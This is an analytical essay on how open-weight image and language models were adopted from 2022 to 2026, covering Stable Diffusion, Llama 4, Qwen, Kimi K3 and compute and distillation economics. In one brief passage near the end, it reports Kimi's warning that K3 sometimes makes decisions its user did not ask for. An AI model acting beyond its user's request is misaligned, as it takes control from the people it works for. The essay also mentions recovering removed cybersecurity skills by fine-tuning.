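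*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025 and found that diffusion models went from less than 1% of all downloads to 20% within a year of Stable Diffusion's release. Many hobbyists shared low-rank adapters, the same small corrections that Hu and colleagues had invented for language models. They trained an adapter on pictures of one character or in one style, then posted the file on Civitai, the main site for sharing image models. By December 2024, Civitai hosted more than 225,000 add-ons of this general kind, 97% of them low-rank adapters, according to *A LoRA is Worth a Thousand Pictures* (2024). Other people fine-tuned the whole model. Two such versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5, DreamShaper and Realistic Vision, had 1.2 million and 1.6 million downloads on Civitai by mid-2025, according to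 *LoRAShield* (2025).

The most important tool was probably ControlNet, which Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, built at Stanford. It is hard to describe in words exactly where an arm should go. ControlNet lets the user supply a second image, such as an outline drawing, a depth map or a stick figure in the right pose, and the model follows it. The method has three parts:

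1. Freeze all the weights of Stable Diffusion.
2. Make a trainable copy of the first half of the network and its middle block, 13 of the 25 blocks in total.
3. Feed the copy the same input plus the user's extra image, and add its output to that of the frozen network.

For a single block $F$ with frozen weights $\Theta$, input $x$ and extra image $c$, the new output is

$$y_c = F(x;\Theta) + Z_2\big(F(x + Z_1(c);\,\Theta_c)\big)$$

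where $\Theta_c$ are the weights of the copy. $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are simple layers whose own weights all start at zero, so at first the added term vanishes and the output is exactly that of the original model. Early training steps therefore can't damage what Stable Diffusion learned from billions of images.

Layers that start full of zeros can still learn. If a layer computes $wx + b$, its output changes with $w$ at the rate $x$, which is generally not zero even when $w$ is. The first update therefore moves the weights of $Z_2$ away from zero, and after that the training signal can pass through $Z_2$ to the copy behind it.

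Training a ControlNet takes about 23% more memory and 34% more time per step than training Stable Diffusion without one, and it works with fewer than 50,000 example images. The model starts following the extra image, such as a sketch or depth map, suddenly rather than gradually, usually within 10,000 steps. When users rated the quality of pictures made from sketches on a scale from 1 to 5, ControlNet averaged 4.22 and the best earlier method averaged 3.21. For depth maps, training on one gaming card gave results competitive with those of industrial models trained on large clusters.

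These tools work together, but only on one family of models. An adapter is a correction to particular weight matrices, and a ControlNet is trained alongside particular frozen weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights only a little, so both usually still work on a fine-tune of the same model. For example, a user can load Realistic Vision, a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.5, with two adapters and a pose ControlNet at once. A newly pretrained model has entirely different weights, so people have to train every tool again, even if the architecture is the same. Each new tool for 1.5 therefore made switching to a successor less attractive.

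### Version 2 changed what prompts meant

Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022, a month after version 1.5. Fortune (2022) found the images noticeably better, and the model could now generate them at 768 by 768 pixels by default. The licence was permissive and the model still ran on a single graphics card. But many users called it a step back, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected*.

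One reason was the text encoder. Version 1 had used OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data OpenAI never disclosed. Version 2 used OpenCLIP, which the non-profit LAION had trained on public data. The new encoder turned the same words into different vectors, so prompts that people had refined over months stopped working. Many had added the game artist Greg Rutkowski's name to their prompts to get polished fantasy art. Willison noted in *Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the Importance of Negative Prompts for Good Results* that this no longer worked, but that listing things to leave out of the picture now worked very well.

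Accounts differ on why the artists' names lost their effect. The Algorithmic Bridge reported that Stability AI had removed the names from the image labels. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, denied this in comments quoted in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. He said that OpenAI's training data contained many artists and celebrities, while LAION's did not. His explanation is more plausible, because version 1 had also learned from LAION's images and could imitate Rutkowski.

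Stability AI had also filtered sexually explicit images out of the training data. It used LAION's detector, which estimates the probability that an image is explicit, and the model card that Microsoft hosts for version 2.1 lists a "conservative" cutoff of 0.1. A cutoff that low also removes many harmless pictures of people. Mostaque's reason for filtering was that a model trained on both pictures of children and sexual images could combine them. He argued that it is hard to remove something from a trained model, but users could easily add what they missed by fine-tuning it.

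That argument relies on fine-tuning to add missing knowledge, which it did poorly in the 2023 experiments with language models. Retraining the text encoder would also have been expensive. Users had little reason to repair version 2 because they could keep using 1.5, which already did what they wanted.

Tools built for Stable Diffusion 1.5 cannot explain why the community rejected version 2, because ControlNet came out three months after version 2 and most adapters came later still. Developers kept building tools for 1.5 partly because people had already decided to stay with it.

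### SDXL, version 3 and FLUX.1

Stability AI did better with SDXL, released in July 2023. SDXL produced images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, its main network was about three times as large as that of Stable Diffusion 1.5, and it again used OpenAI's CLIP, alongside a larger OpenCLIP encoder. Justin Maier, the founder of Civitai, complained that SDXL was worse at drawing human bodies because Stability AI had again filtered out adult images. People adopted it anyway, so filtered data alone does not prevent adoption. The licence was permissive, and for many users the better images were worth the work of rebuilding their tools.

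The move to SDXL was slow. In December 2024, 17 months after SDXL's release, 31% of the low-rank adapters on Civitai were still for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 25% were for SDXL and its variants. Meanwhile, fine-tuners had trained SDXL so heavily on illustrations that some of the resulting models, such as Pony and Illustrious, became starting points for other people's adapters.

Within hours of Stable Diffusion 3's release on 12 June 2024, users filled the Stable Diffusion forum on Reddit with pictures of mangled hands and upside-down bodies, according to 404 Media's *Stable Diffusion 3's Disastrous Launch Could Change the AI Landscape Forever*. Many blamed the filtering of sexual images. Stability AI's research paper confirmed the filtering, but nobody outside the company could show that it caused the problem. The Decoder's *Stability AI apologizes for disappointing Stable Diffusion 3* reports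 that Stability AI said its own tests had ranked the model above SDXL on following prompts, variety, detail and overall quality. The tests apparently included too few images of people lying on grass, which users soon found the model drew badly.

The licence was a separate problem. Maier feared that it gave Stability AI power over every model fine-tuned from version 3, and even over models trained on the images version 3 produced. The company was short of money, and a future owner might demand fees or have the models taken down. On 17 June, Civitai banned version 3 and anything trained on its output. Kent Keirsey, head of the image-generation company Invoke, objected that fine-tuners would not own what they made. Keirsey, Maier and the developer of the popular interface ComfyUI then announced a joint effort to promote openly licensed models. Stability AI apologised for the model's quality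 and rewrote the licence to allow free commercial use by anyone with less than $1 million in annual revenue. It also promised a much better version within weeks.

In August 2024, Black Forest Labs, a rival company founded by several of the researchers behind the original Stable Diffusion, released FLUX.1, a model with 12 billion parameters. It drew hands well, followed long prompts and could put readable text into pictures. The company published one version, schnell, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but licensed the better one, dev, only for non-commercial use. People still adopted dev in large numbers, and by spring 2025 it had 1.1 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, according to *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025).

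Version 1.5 still had more than 3 million. Longpre and colleagues count only downloads of models uploaded in the previous year, to exclude old software that fetches models automatically. Among models uploaded between August 2024 and August 2025, a copy of 1.5 ranked second, behind DeepSeek's R1. The copy counted as new because Runway, which had hosted the original, deleted it in August 2024 and other people uploaded it again.

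The strongest open image models at the start of 2026 included FLUX.2, with 32 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen-Image, with 20 billion. Alibaba's Z-Image, with only 6 billion, was much easier to run at home. Yet *Monet* (2026), a September survey of nearly 24,000 image models that people had tailored for harmful services, shows how long old base models stay in use. Of the models with a named base, 36% used Illustrious and 22% used Pony, both descended from SDXL, and another 22% used the first two versions of Stable Diffusion. The sample is a poor guide to image generation in general, and it includes models made over several years, but the people who made them were clearly not choosing base models by leaderboard rank.

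### Llama 4

Meta had no reason to expect a similar problem with Llama. Fine-tuners had adopted each of the first three generations, and Llama 3 had made Meta the leading supplier of base models for language. On 5 April 2025, it published two Llama 4 models and described a third:

| Model | Total parameters | Parameters per token | Weights published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 109 billion | 17 billion | Yes |
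| Maverick | 400 billion | 17 billion | Yes |
| Behemoth | Almost 2 trillion | 288 billion | No |

All three Llama 4 models are mixture-of-experts models that accept images as input. Meta was still training Behemoth and had used it as a teacher model for the two smaller ones.

Meta advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena, where people vote for the answer they prefer from two anonymous models. The score ranked second overall, but it came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation and did not publish. That version's answers were long, chatty and full of emojis. LMArena said Meta's interpretation of its rules did not match what it expected of developers. It then tested the published weights, which came 32nd. Both versions were called Maverick, so the 30-place difference presumably came from post-training. Crowd workers had similarly rewarded style in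 2023.

Results on independent tests were disappointing too. On a programming test run by the developers of Aider, a coding assistant, Maverick solved about 16% of the exercises, while DeepSeek's V3-0324, released two weeks earlier, solved 55%. Artificial Analysis, which combines several benchmarks into one index, also ranked Maverick below V3-0324. Meta blamed some of the poor results on faulty setups at the companies hosting the models, and denied training on test questions. Even if some scores were a little too low, Llama 4 did not raise the best open-weight score on these tests.

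Training compute makes the result less surprising. Meta reported about 22 trillion training tokens for Maverick and 40 trillion for Scout, which by the usual rule comes to

$$6 \times 17 \times 10^9 \times 22 \times 10^{12} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{24}$$

operations for Maverick and $4.1 \times 10^{24}$ for Scout. DeepSeek had used $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ for V3, and Meta itself had used $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ for the largest Llama 3.1 model. The published Llama 4 models therefore took only 6% and 11% as much compute as a model Meta had released nine months earlier. These figures leave out the cost of training Behemoth, from which the smaller models learned. The large increase in pretraining was in Behemoth, and Meta postponed that model and never published it.

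### From Llama to Qwen

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) measures adoption by counting derivatives of about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. It includes derivatives whose pages list one of these models as the base and that have more than five downloads, excluding conversions to other file formats. Meta's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024 and had fallen to 11% by February 2026. The share for Alibaba's Qwen models rose from 1% to 69% over roughly two years.

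The dates suggest that Llama's decline began before Llama 4, although Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* calls 2025 the end of Llama. Lambert and Brand trace Qwen's rise to Qwen2.5, which Alibaba released in September 2024, seven months before Llama 4. Fine-tuners were already leaving Llama, and Llama 4 gave them no reason to return. Alibaba released Qwen3 in the same month as Llama 4, in sizes from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters.

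On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosted models, Meta's share of the text processed by open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. The data cover only the ten most-used open models each month, so "zero" means no Llama model was among them.

Lambert and Brand also write that adoption of Llama "plateaued" after Llama 4. Its share of derivatives did, but its downloads rose in their data from 324 million in September 2025 to 476 million in March 2026. Some of that growth may be because they removed suspicious spikes only from the earlier data. But the older Llama models were clearly still popular. In May 2026, Llama 3.1 models were the most downloaded in two of their size categories, 7 to 9 billion and 50 to 100 billion parameters. No Llama 4 model was in the top ten in any size category.

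Newer figures show a wider gap:

| Measure | Qwen | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Share of new derivatives, February 2026 | 69% | 11% |
| Downloads of tracked language models up to March 2026 | 942 million | 476 million |
| Hugging Face downloads in 2026, reported in August | 2,045 million | 227 million |
| Derivatives on Hugging Face, August 2026 | 151,448 | About 58,000 |

The two rows of downloads cover different sets of models, so they don't show a trend. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) gives the August download figures, and Constellation Research quotes the number of Qwen derivatives from Hugging Face's report of that month. The same report says Qwen has 2.6 times as many derivatives as all of Meta's models, which gives the 58,000 for Meta, and 4.7 times as many as Llama alone.

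Alibaba's own figures are higher than Hugging Face's. The company counts more than 300,000 derivatives, twice Hugging Face's number, and more than 3 billion downloads in six months, according to *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). CCPIT describes the 3 billion as a cumulative total across all platforms, which is easier to reconcile with Hugging Face's figures.

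Download counts also depend heavily on how downloads are counted. Lambert and Brand include every request for a file, so a program that fetches the same small model each night adds to the total each time. Longpre and colleagues count one download per user per day. By their measure, DeepSeek had 9.6% of the downloads of models uploaded between August 2024 and August 2025, and Qwen only 4.6%. Both studies show downloads shifting toward Chinese developers. In Longpre and colleagues' data, Chinese developers overtook American ones in that year, with 17.1% of downloads against 15.8%. These shares cover models of all kinds, including image and speech models. Meta was not among the ten most downloaded developers, although the period included Llama 4's first four months.

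Hugging Face also reports that people added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day throughout the first seven months of 2026, a steadier rate than a cycle of releases would be expected to produce. This does not contradict the claim that most of the gain comes early, because derivatives can arrive at a steady rate while bringing smaller and smaller improvements.

### What adoption required

Users judged the models by trying them on their own work, often within a day. Stability AI's internal tests and Meta's LMArena score both looked good, but neither predicted how people would receive the models. A forecaster should not rely much on a developer's own results until outsiders have tried the published weights.

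A restrictive licence seems to matter most when the model is not clearly better. Stable Diffusion 2 failed despite its permissive licence, while FLUX.1-dev succeeded with a non-commercial one. Fine-tuners also accepted Llama 3's licence, even though it had unusual conditions. Stable Diffusion 3's licence hurt the model because it worried Civitai, which banned the model and so cut it off from the people who would have fixed its errors in human anatomy. Llama 4's licence did not let individuals or companies based in the European Union use the models directly.

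A model's size limits how many people can work with it. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. The smallest Llama 4 model needs about 55 gigabytes of memory at 4 bits per weight, more than any gaming card has. Although each token uses only 17 billion parameters, all 109 billion have to be in memory. Llama 4 was the first generation of Llama without a version that a student could fine-tune.

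But size doesn't fully explain Scout's low adoption. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is slightly larger and came out four months later. By May 2026 it had 37.8 million downloads, the most of any model with 100 to 250 billion parameters. The tenth most downloaded model in that group had only 3.5 million, and Scout was not in the top ten. gpt-oss-120b was much better at reasoning and had an Apache 2.0 licence, so people with the hardware to run either model had good reasons to prefer it.

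Existing tools delay a change of base model, but they don't prevent it. They helped Stable Diffusion 1.5 keep its users for years, and about a tenth of new derivatives were still built on Llama long after better models were available. The tools matter less for language models, where fine-tuners can reuse most of their work on the next model. This may be why fine-tuners left Llama faster than image makers left Stable Diffusion 1.5.

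### Meta's Muse models

Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without publishing the weights. On 10 August, it released Muse Glimmer under an Apache 2.0 licence. The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026) calls this a partial return to open models. Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters, all of which process every token, and Meta trained it mostly by distillation from Muse Spark. Business Today's *Meta unveils Muse Glimmer* reports that it learned from Muse Spark's logits, the scores Muse Spark gives to every possible next token. Logits contain much more information than the finished text, and an outsider who distils a closed model through an API usually cannot get them all.

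Glimmer avoids the two most obvious obstacles to adopting Llama 4. Quantization shrinks it from more than 55 gigabytes to less than 20. Digital Trends' *Meta's new AI model runs entirely offline* reports that one compressed version fits on a gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory and loses about 1% in accuracy. In Meta's comparison with the similarly sized Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6, Glimmer was better at planning and tasks with many steps but worse at operating a desktop computer. These results are respectable, but Qwen's users may need a larger advantage to switch.

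Meta published the weights of Muse Spark itself on 15 October, as Mark Zuckerberg had promised in August. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model can run at home on two Mac Studio computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. It has 816 billion parameters, so even this setup can hold it only at about 10 bits per weight or fewer. The licence also restricts commercial use. If the pattern of earlier releases holds, the weaker Glimmer will attract far more derivatives than Muse Spark Open.

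## The open-weight releases of 2026: very large models, adapted mostly by their makers

Meta published Muse Spark Open in October 2026 with 816 billion parameters, which was not unusual for a leading open-weight model that year. Most had about a trillion, and the largest had 2.8 trillion. The largest LLaMA model of 2023 had 65 billion, and people could fine-tune it on one professional GPU.

### The main releases

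Most of the dates, sizes and licences below come from Sebastian Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, a catalogue of open-weight model designs. The January and February entries come from *LLM Timeline*, a list of model releases, and the details of Ergo come from Business Standard's *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*.

| Model | Developer | Weights published | Parameters, total / per token | Licence | Pretraining |
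|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 to K2.7 Code | Moonshot AI | January to 12 June | 1 trillion / 32 billion | Modified MIT (K2.7 Code) | Continued from K2 |
| GLM-5 to GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | February to 17 June | 744 billion / 40 billion | MIT (GLM-5.2) | New for GLM-5 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | 24 April | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | MIT | New |
| Inkling | Thinking Machines Lab | 15 July | 975 billion / 41 billion | Apache 2.0 | Probably new |
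| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 27 July | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | Kimi K3 License | New |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 21 September | 1.02 trillion / 42 billion | MIT | Reused from V2.5-Pro |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI | 29 October | 1 trillion / 52 billion | Mistral's own | New |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 4 November | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | Kimi K3.1 Pro License | Reused from K3 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 1 December | 1.1 trillion / 55 billion | Amazon's own | New |

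The last column rests partly on inference. A developer can't easily reuse trained weights in a network of a different shape, so a large change in size usually means a new pretraining run. GLM-5 has twice as many parameters as GLM-4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro has more than twice as many as V3, and Mistral Large 4 has 1.5 times as many as Mistral Large 3. Ergo is the first open-weight model that Amazon developed itself. Inkling is the least certain case, but its attention layers track word order differently from those of most of the other models, so the company probably didn't start from someone else's weights.

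### New runs, continued runs and updates

Kimi K2.5 falls between a new base model and an old one. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot pretrained the original K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, which by the usual rule takes

$$6 \times 32 \times 10^9 \times 15.5 \times 10^{12} \approx 3.0 \times 10^{24}$$

operations. For K2.5, Moonshot continued from there on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and images, another $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations. DeepSeek's two continuations of V3 had added only 12% to the original run, while this one nearly doubled it. In compute terms K2.5 is as good as a new base model, although some of that compute went into teaching it to see, and its text scores may have gained less than the total suggests. Even so, both runs together come to about 15% of what Meta spent on the largest Llama 3.1 in 2024.

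The later K2 models look like ordinary updates. Raschka describes K2.7 Code as keeping the text architecture of K2.5 and K2.6, and says the focus moved to coding agents.

K3 is a new base model with a new attention design, a new way of routing tokens and nearly three times as many parameters as K2. Even if Moonshot trained it on only as many tokens as K2, training would have taken about $9.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Moonshot claims in its announcement (Kimi, 2026) that changes to the architecture, training and data together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability.

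According to an outsider's research notes on the technical report, titled *Kimi K3*, Moonshot pretrained the model in four stages, raising the length of text it could read from about 8,000 tokens to a million. After supervised fine-tuning, Moonshot used reinforcement learning to train nine experts, each for a particular combination of subject and amount of reasoning, and distilled all nine into one model. DeepSeek had done much the same with its specialists for V3.2. Moonshot's distillation was "on-policy", meaning that the student model generates the answers and is trained on the teachers' feedback on each token. This works well when a company owns the teachers, but an API rarely gives outsiders the token probabilities they would need.

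Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3. According to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, it ran large-scale reinforcement learning on K3 across hundreds of fields and replaced some of the full attention layers with sparse ones of the kind DeepSeek used in V3.2. Raschka says Moonshot converted 24 out of 93 layers. Xiaomi likewise made MiMo-V2.6-Pro by applying reinforcement learning to the text model of V2.5-Pro.

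GLM-5.4, which Raschka dates to 23 November with no licence announced, is harder to classify. It has 78 layers, as many as GLM-5.2, but runs the middle 28 twice for every token, so each token passes through 106. This adds computation per token without requiring more memory for weights. Z.ai may have reused earlier pretraining, since the layer counts match, but that is far from proof.

### Whether steps still come with new base models

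Moonshot's two releases in the second half of the year are useful to compare because K3 was a new base model and K3.1 Pro was mostly further post-training. Moonshot compared K3 with only one other open-weight model, GLM-5.2. The K3 and GLM-5.2 scores come from the model card Kimi published, and the K3.1 Pro scores come from Moonshot's figures in IT之家's report.

| Test | GLM-5.2, June | K3, July | K3.1 Pro, November |
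|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 46.2 | 67.5 | 75.5 |
| OfficeQA Pro (questions about a large set of PDFs) | 41.4 | 63.3 | 67.4 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.2 | 93.5 | 94.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | – | 56.0 | 70.0 |

The new base model brought the larger gain on every benchmark where all three models have a score. But K3 also had new post-training and came from a different company, so the 21-point gain on DeepSWE doesn't measure what pretraining contributed. The 8-point gain from K3 to K3.1 Pro is easier to attribute, because the main change apart from the converted attention layers was the post-training. It also added 14 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a large collection of difficult questions written by experts.

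These are the developer's own results, and news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* pointed out at the announcement that nobody had yet checked them. Agent Arena has since provided some outside support. Its operator collects sessions in which people use a model as an agent and looks for signs of success or failure, such as a user confirming that a task is done, a complaint, a correction or a failed command. It uses randomisation to estimate how much better or worse than average each model makes the outcome. Over more than 17,500 sessions, K3.1 Pro scored +5.1%, compared with +0.9% for K3. It ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall. It improved most clearly at running commands without errors, where K3 had been below average.

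So in November a derivative raised the best open-weight score on the same pretraining, as R1 had done in January 2025. Nor does a new base model guarantee a step. Ergo came out a month after K3.1 Pro, and in Amazon's own tests it trailed on DeepSWE by 74.2% to 77.9%, according to Business Today's *Amazon releases Ergo, a 1.1-trillion-parameter AI model*. Ergo did win on Amazon's internal software benchmark, but on a broader index K3.1 Pro still led the open-weight models two days after Ergo's release, as Raschka (2026) found in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

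Four models were at or near the top of the open-weight field when they came out: K2.5 in January, GLM-5 in February, K3 in July and K3.1 Pro in November. Two were new base models, one had nearly doubled its pretraining, and K3.1 Pro was an update. The claim that the lead changes hands mostly with new base models barely holds for these releases, and it holds partly because K3.1 Pro took the lead from another Moonshot model. A forecaster who watched only for new pretraining runs would have missed K3.1 Pro, but watching the companies that own the base models would have caught all four, since none came from an outside fine-tuner.

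### What Kimi K3 demands

Each routed expert in K3 normally consists of three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers. With 896 experts in each of 92 layers, that makes

$$92 \times 896 \times 3 \times 3{,}584 \times 3{,}072 \approx 2.72 \times 10^{12}$$

parameters, about 97% of the model. Moonshot stores weights at 4 bits, and SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model* gives the group size as 32. Every 32 weights share one 8-bit scaling constant, which brings the cost to 4.25 bits per weight and the experts to about 1.45 terabytes. The published checkpoint takes about 1.56 terabytes. The difference is what some 57 billion parameters at 16 bits would need, which is plausible for the attention layers and the other parts outside the experts.

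Serving the model requires holding all of this in fast memory, which takes 20 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, before storing any users' conversations. Dell lists K3 as compatible with a server built around NVIDIA's B300, and eight of those chips have about 2.3 terabytes of memory in total. The remaining 740 gigabytes can hold the context of users' conversations. By Raschka's estimate of 27 kibibytes per token, one conversation at the maximum length of a million tokens fills about 29 gigabytes, so the server could hold around 25 of them, or far more short ones.

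Moonshot recommends 64 or more accelerators, mainly for efficiency. The model sends each token to 16 of its 896 experts, so an average expert handles one token in 56. With few users, the chips spend much of their time loading experts' weights to process only a token or two. A large group of chips can serve many users at once, so each expert processes more tokens each time its weights are loaded. Unlike a hobbyist, a company can spread the cost of the chips across thousands of customers.

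Compression helps a little. *Kimi K3 Cubic 2.5Bit*, a compressed version by an outside developer, should need about 875 gigabytes, judging by its bit width. Its instructions are for running it on eight GPUs, which still means over 100 gigabytes per GPU.

Fine-tuning every weight needs much more memory. Ordinary fine-tuning of the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA needed at least 780 gigabytes, or 12 bytes per parameter. At that rate K3 would need 33.6 terabytes, the memory of 117 B300s, not counting the intermediate results of each calculation.

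The computation is a smaller obstacle. One pass over a set as large as R1's 800,000 examples, about 4.3 billion tokens, takes

$$6 \times 104 \times 10^9 \times 4.3 \times 10^9 \approx 2.7 \times 10^{21}$$

operations. A chip sustaining $10^{15}$ operations a second would need a month, and 117 of them less than seven hours. The difficulty is getting that many connected chips at once, along with people who know how to keep them all working.

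Low-rank fine-tuning is something a well-funded lab could try. Moonshot trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights from supervised fine-tuning onward, so a fine-tuner can freeze them as they are, without the extra loss that quantization normally causes. Even a rank-8 correction to every expert matrix, though, has about 13 billion trainable numbers, as many as the second-smallest LLaMA. At 12 bytes each, they need 160 gigabytes, which still fits in the eight-GPU server for short texts. Reinforcement learning would cost far more.

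### What outsiders built, and on what

Outsiders have done little of this in public. Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog* (2026) lists one outside derivative of K3, Ember-1, which the hosting company Fireworks made in September to shorten the model's reasoning. It makes sense that a host would go first, since it already has the chips and saves computation on every reasoning token it avoids. K3 reasons at its highest effort by default, and Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for it at launch.

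The known derivatives for coding mostly start from much smaller models:

- Prime Intellect built INTELLECT-3 and its February 2026 update on GLM-4.5-Air-Base, a raw base model with 106 billion parameters, from Z.ai's previous generation.
- The Allen Institute for AI built SERA, a coding agent, on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. *LLM Timeline* quotes a cost of about $2,000 for the data and training, and credits most of the work to a single researcher.
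- BTL-3 adds a rank-32 correction for coding and tool use to Qwen3.6-27B. The file is 934 megabytes.
- Weibo's VibeThinker-3B started from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model and gained mainly from reinforcement learning with checked answers.

Moonshot itself made the coding version of its trillion-parameter K2. These catalogues surely miss some work, since a company that post-trains a large open model for its own coding product doesn't have to publish the result or even name the base model. The public record is therefore good evidence of how hobbyists and researchers adapt models, but poor evidence of how companies do.

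Hobbyists mostly work with models of around 30 billion parameters or fewer, which fit on one GPU when compressed. Nous Research, a group known for its fine-tunes, published a version of Qwen3.8-27B in November, less than three months after Alibaba released the original. Muse Glimmer is also aimed at hobbyists.

They face another obstacle besides size. The K3 checkpoint is a finished reasoning model, and its reasoning can't be switched off. Kimi warns that its output can become unstable if the software fails to pass back its earlier reasoning, and that it sometimes makes decisions its user did not ask for. Anyone who fine-tunes it starts with these behaviors. Large raw base models do exist, including a 535-billion-parameter model from the Marin project in November and Baidu's 280-billion-parameter ERNIE 5.5 Flash. A fine-tuner who wants to choose all the post-training can start from one of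 these, but has to do a great deal of reinforcement learning to catch up with K3.1 Pro.

GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro and MiMo-V2.6-Pro are released under the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions. K3.1 Pro's licence also permits fine-tuning and redistribution, but a company that offers the model to others as a service and earns more than $20 million a year has to sign an agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. This requirement will affect few hobbyists, but it will apply to large hosting companies, which are the outsiders best equipped to adapt the model.

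Moonshot also removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse. The released model solves 81% of the problems on Moonshot's internal cybersecurity test, compared with 90.5% for the unrestricted version. An outsider with enough hardware might recover some of the difference by fine-tuning, which is one reason it matters who can adapt such models.

### Ten times less compute

Most companies that publish leading open weights have much less compute than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimates in *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. Epoch considers three ways that companies with less compute could be staying close to the leaders: inventing better methods, copying other developers' methods,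 and learning from the stronger models' outputs. Each narrows the gap only to the extent that it helps these companies more than the leaders, so a method that makes everyone three times as efficient would leave a tenfold gap unchanged.

Epoch concludes that richer AI companies probably innovate faster than poorer ones. Finding new methods takes experiments, which use most of the compute at AI companies, and richer companies can run more of them, at larger scale. They also pay more. Epoch puts junior researchers' pay at roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Chinese researchers who move to American institutions mostly stay. Epoch also notes that OpenAI and Google developed transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models. The argument for poorer companies is that scarcity forces them to be efficient and makes risky ideas easier to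 try. DeepSeek's group-relative reinforcement learning is a good example.

Copying is quicker than inventing, and it has worked before. A small academic team came close to reproducing DeepMind's protein-folding model AlphaFold 2 within seven months, and several companies had reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. Epoch estimates that training R1 took $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations and speculates that o1 took $4 \times 10^{25}$. Researchers who change jobs also take knowledge with them, for example from OpenAI to Mistral, but others move in the opposite direction. Even a company that understands a new method on the day it is released must still train a model with it, which may take three months. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently still need to do research despite copying.

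Open developers copied one another's designs freely in 2026. Moonshot, Z.ai, Tencent and Mistral all used versions of DeepSeek's sparse attention. Z.ai and InclusionAI, the developer of the Ling models, adopted Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention. Epoch is right that closed companies can read the same papers, so this sharing gives open developers no exclusive advantage over them. But it saves ten companies with modest budgets from each paying for the same experiments, so comparing any one of them with Anthropic overstates the gap, though nobody has measured by how much.

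### Distillation from closed models

That leaves the third way, which in practice means training on a closed model's answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude. Epoch estimates that MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion tokens from its exchanges with Claude. That is less than 1% of the text Moonshot used to pretrain K2, but over 20 times as much as DeepSeek needed to distil R1 into smaller models. Nathan Lambert, whom Epoch cites, thinks that much data could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training.

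Others infer distillation from a model's weaknesses. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that a British government institute found K3 far behind the frontier in cybersecurity. It adds that K3 was also behind in mathematics and that both weaknesses could point to distillation. This evidence is weak, because a company with limited compute that concentrates on coding and office work would produce the same uneven profile without distillation, and Moonshot deliberately weakened K3.1 Pro's cyber skills. The Decoder also notes that Chinese developers are often accused of distillation, and that American supporters of open weights increasingly defend it as a legitimate technique.

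Estimates of how much distillation helps are rough. Epoch expresses the gain as pretraining compute saved, much as the 2023 review of post-training gains did. For the Qwen models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, it estimates a several-fold saving on GPQA Diamond and a more than hundredfold saving on the MATH benchmark. These estimates differ so much for the same models that neither should be taken as the gain in general capability.

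Two broader comparisons give smaller figures. The Allen Institute's OLMo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so six is an upper limit on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. This second comparison deserves little weight because it rests on chat ratings, and Epoch itself notes that the mini models do much worse on some tests, especially those that require a lot of knowledge.

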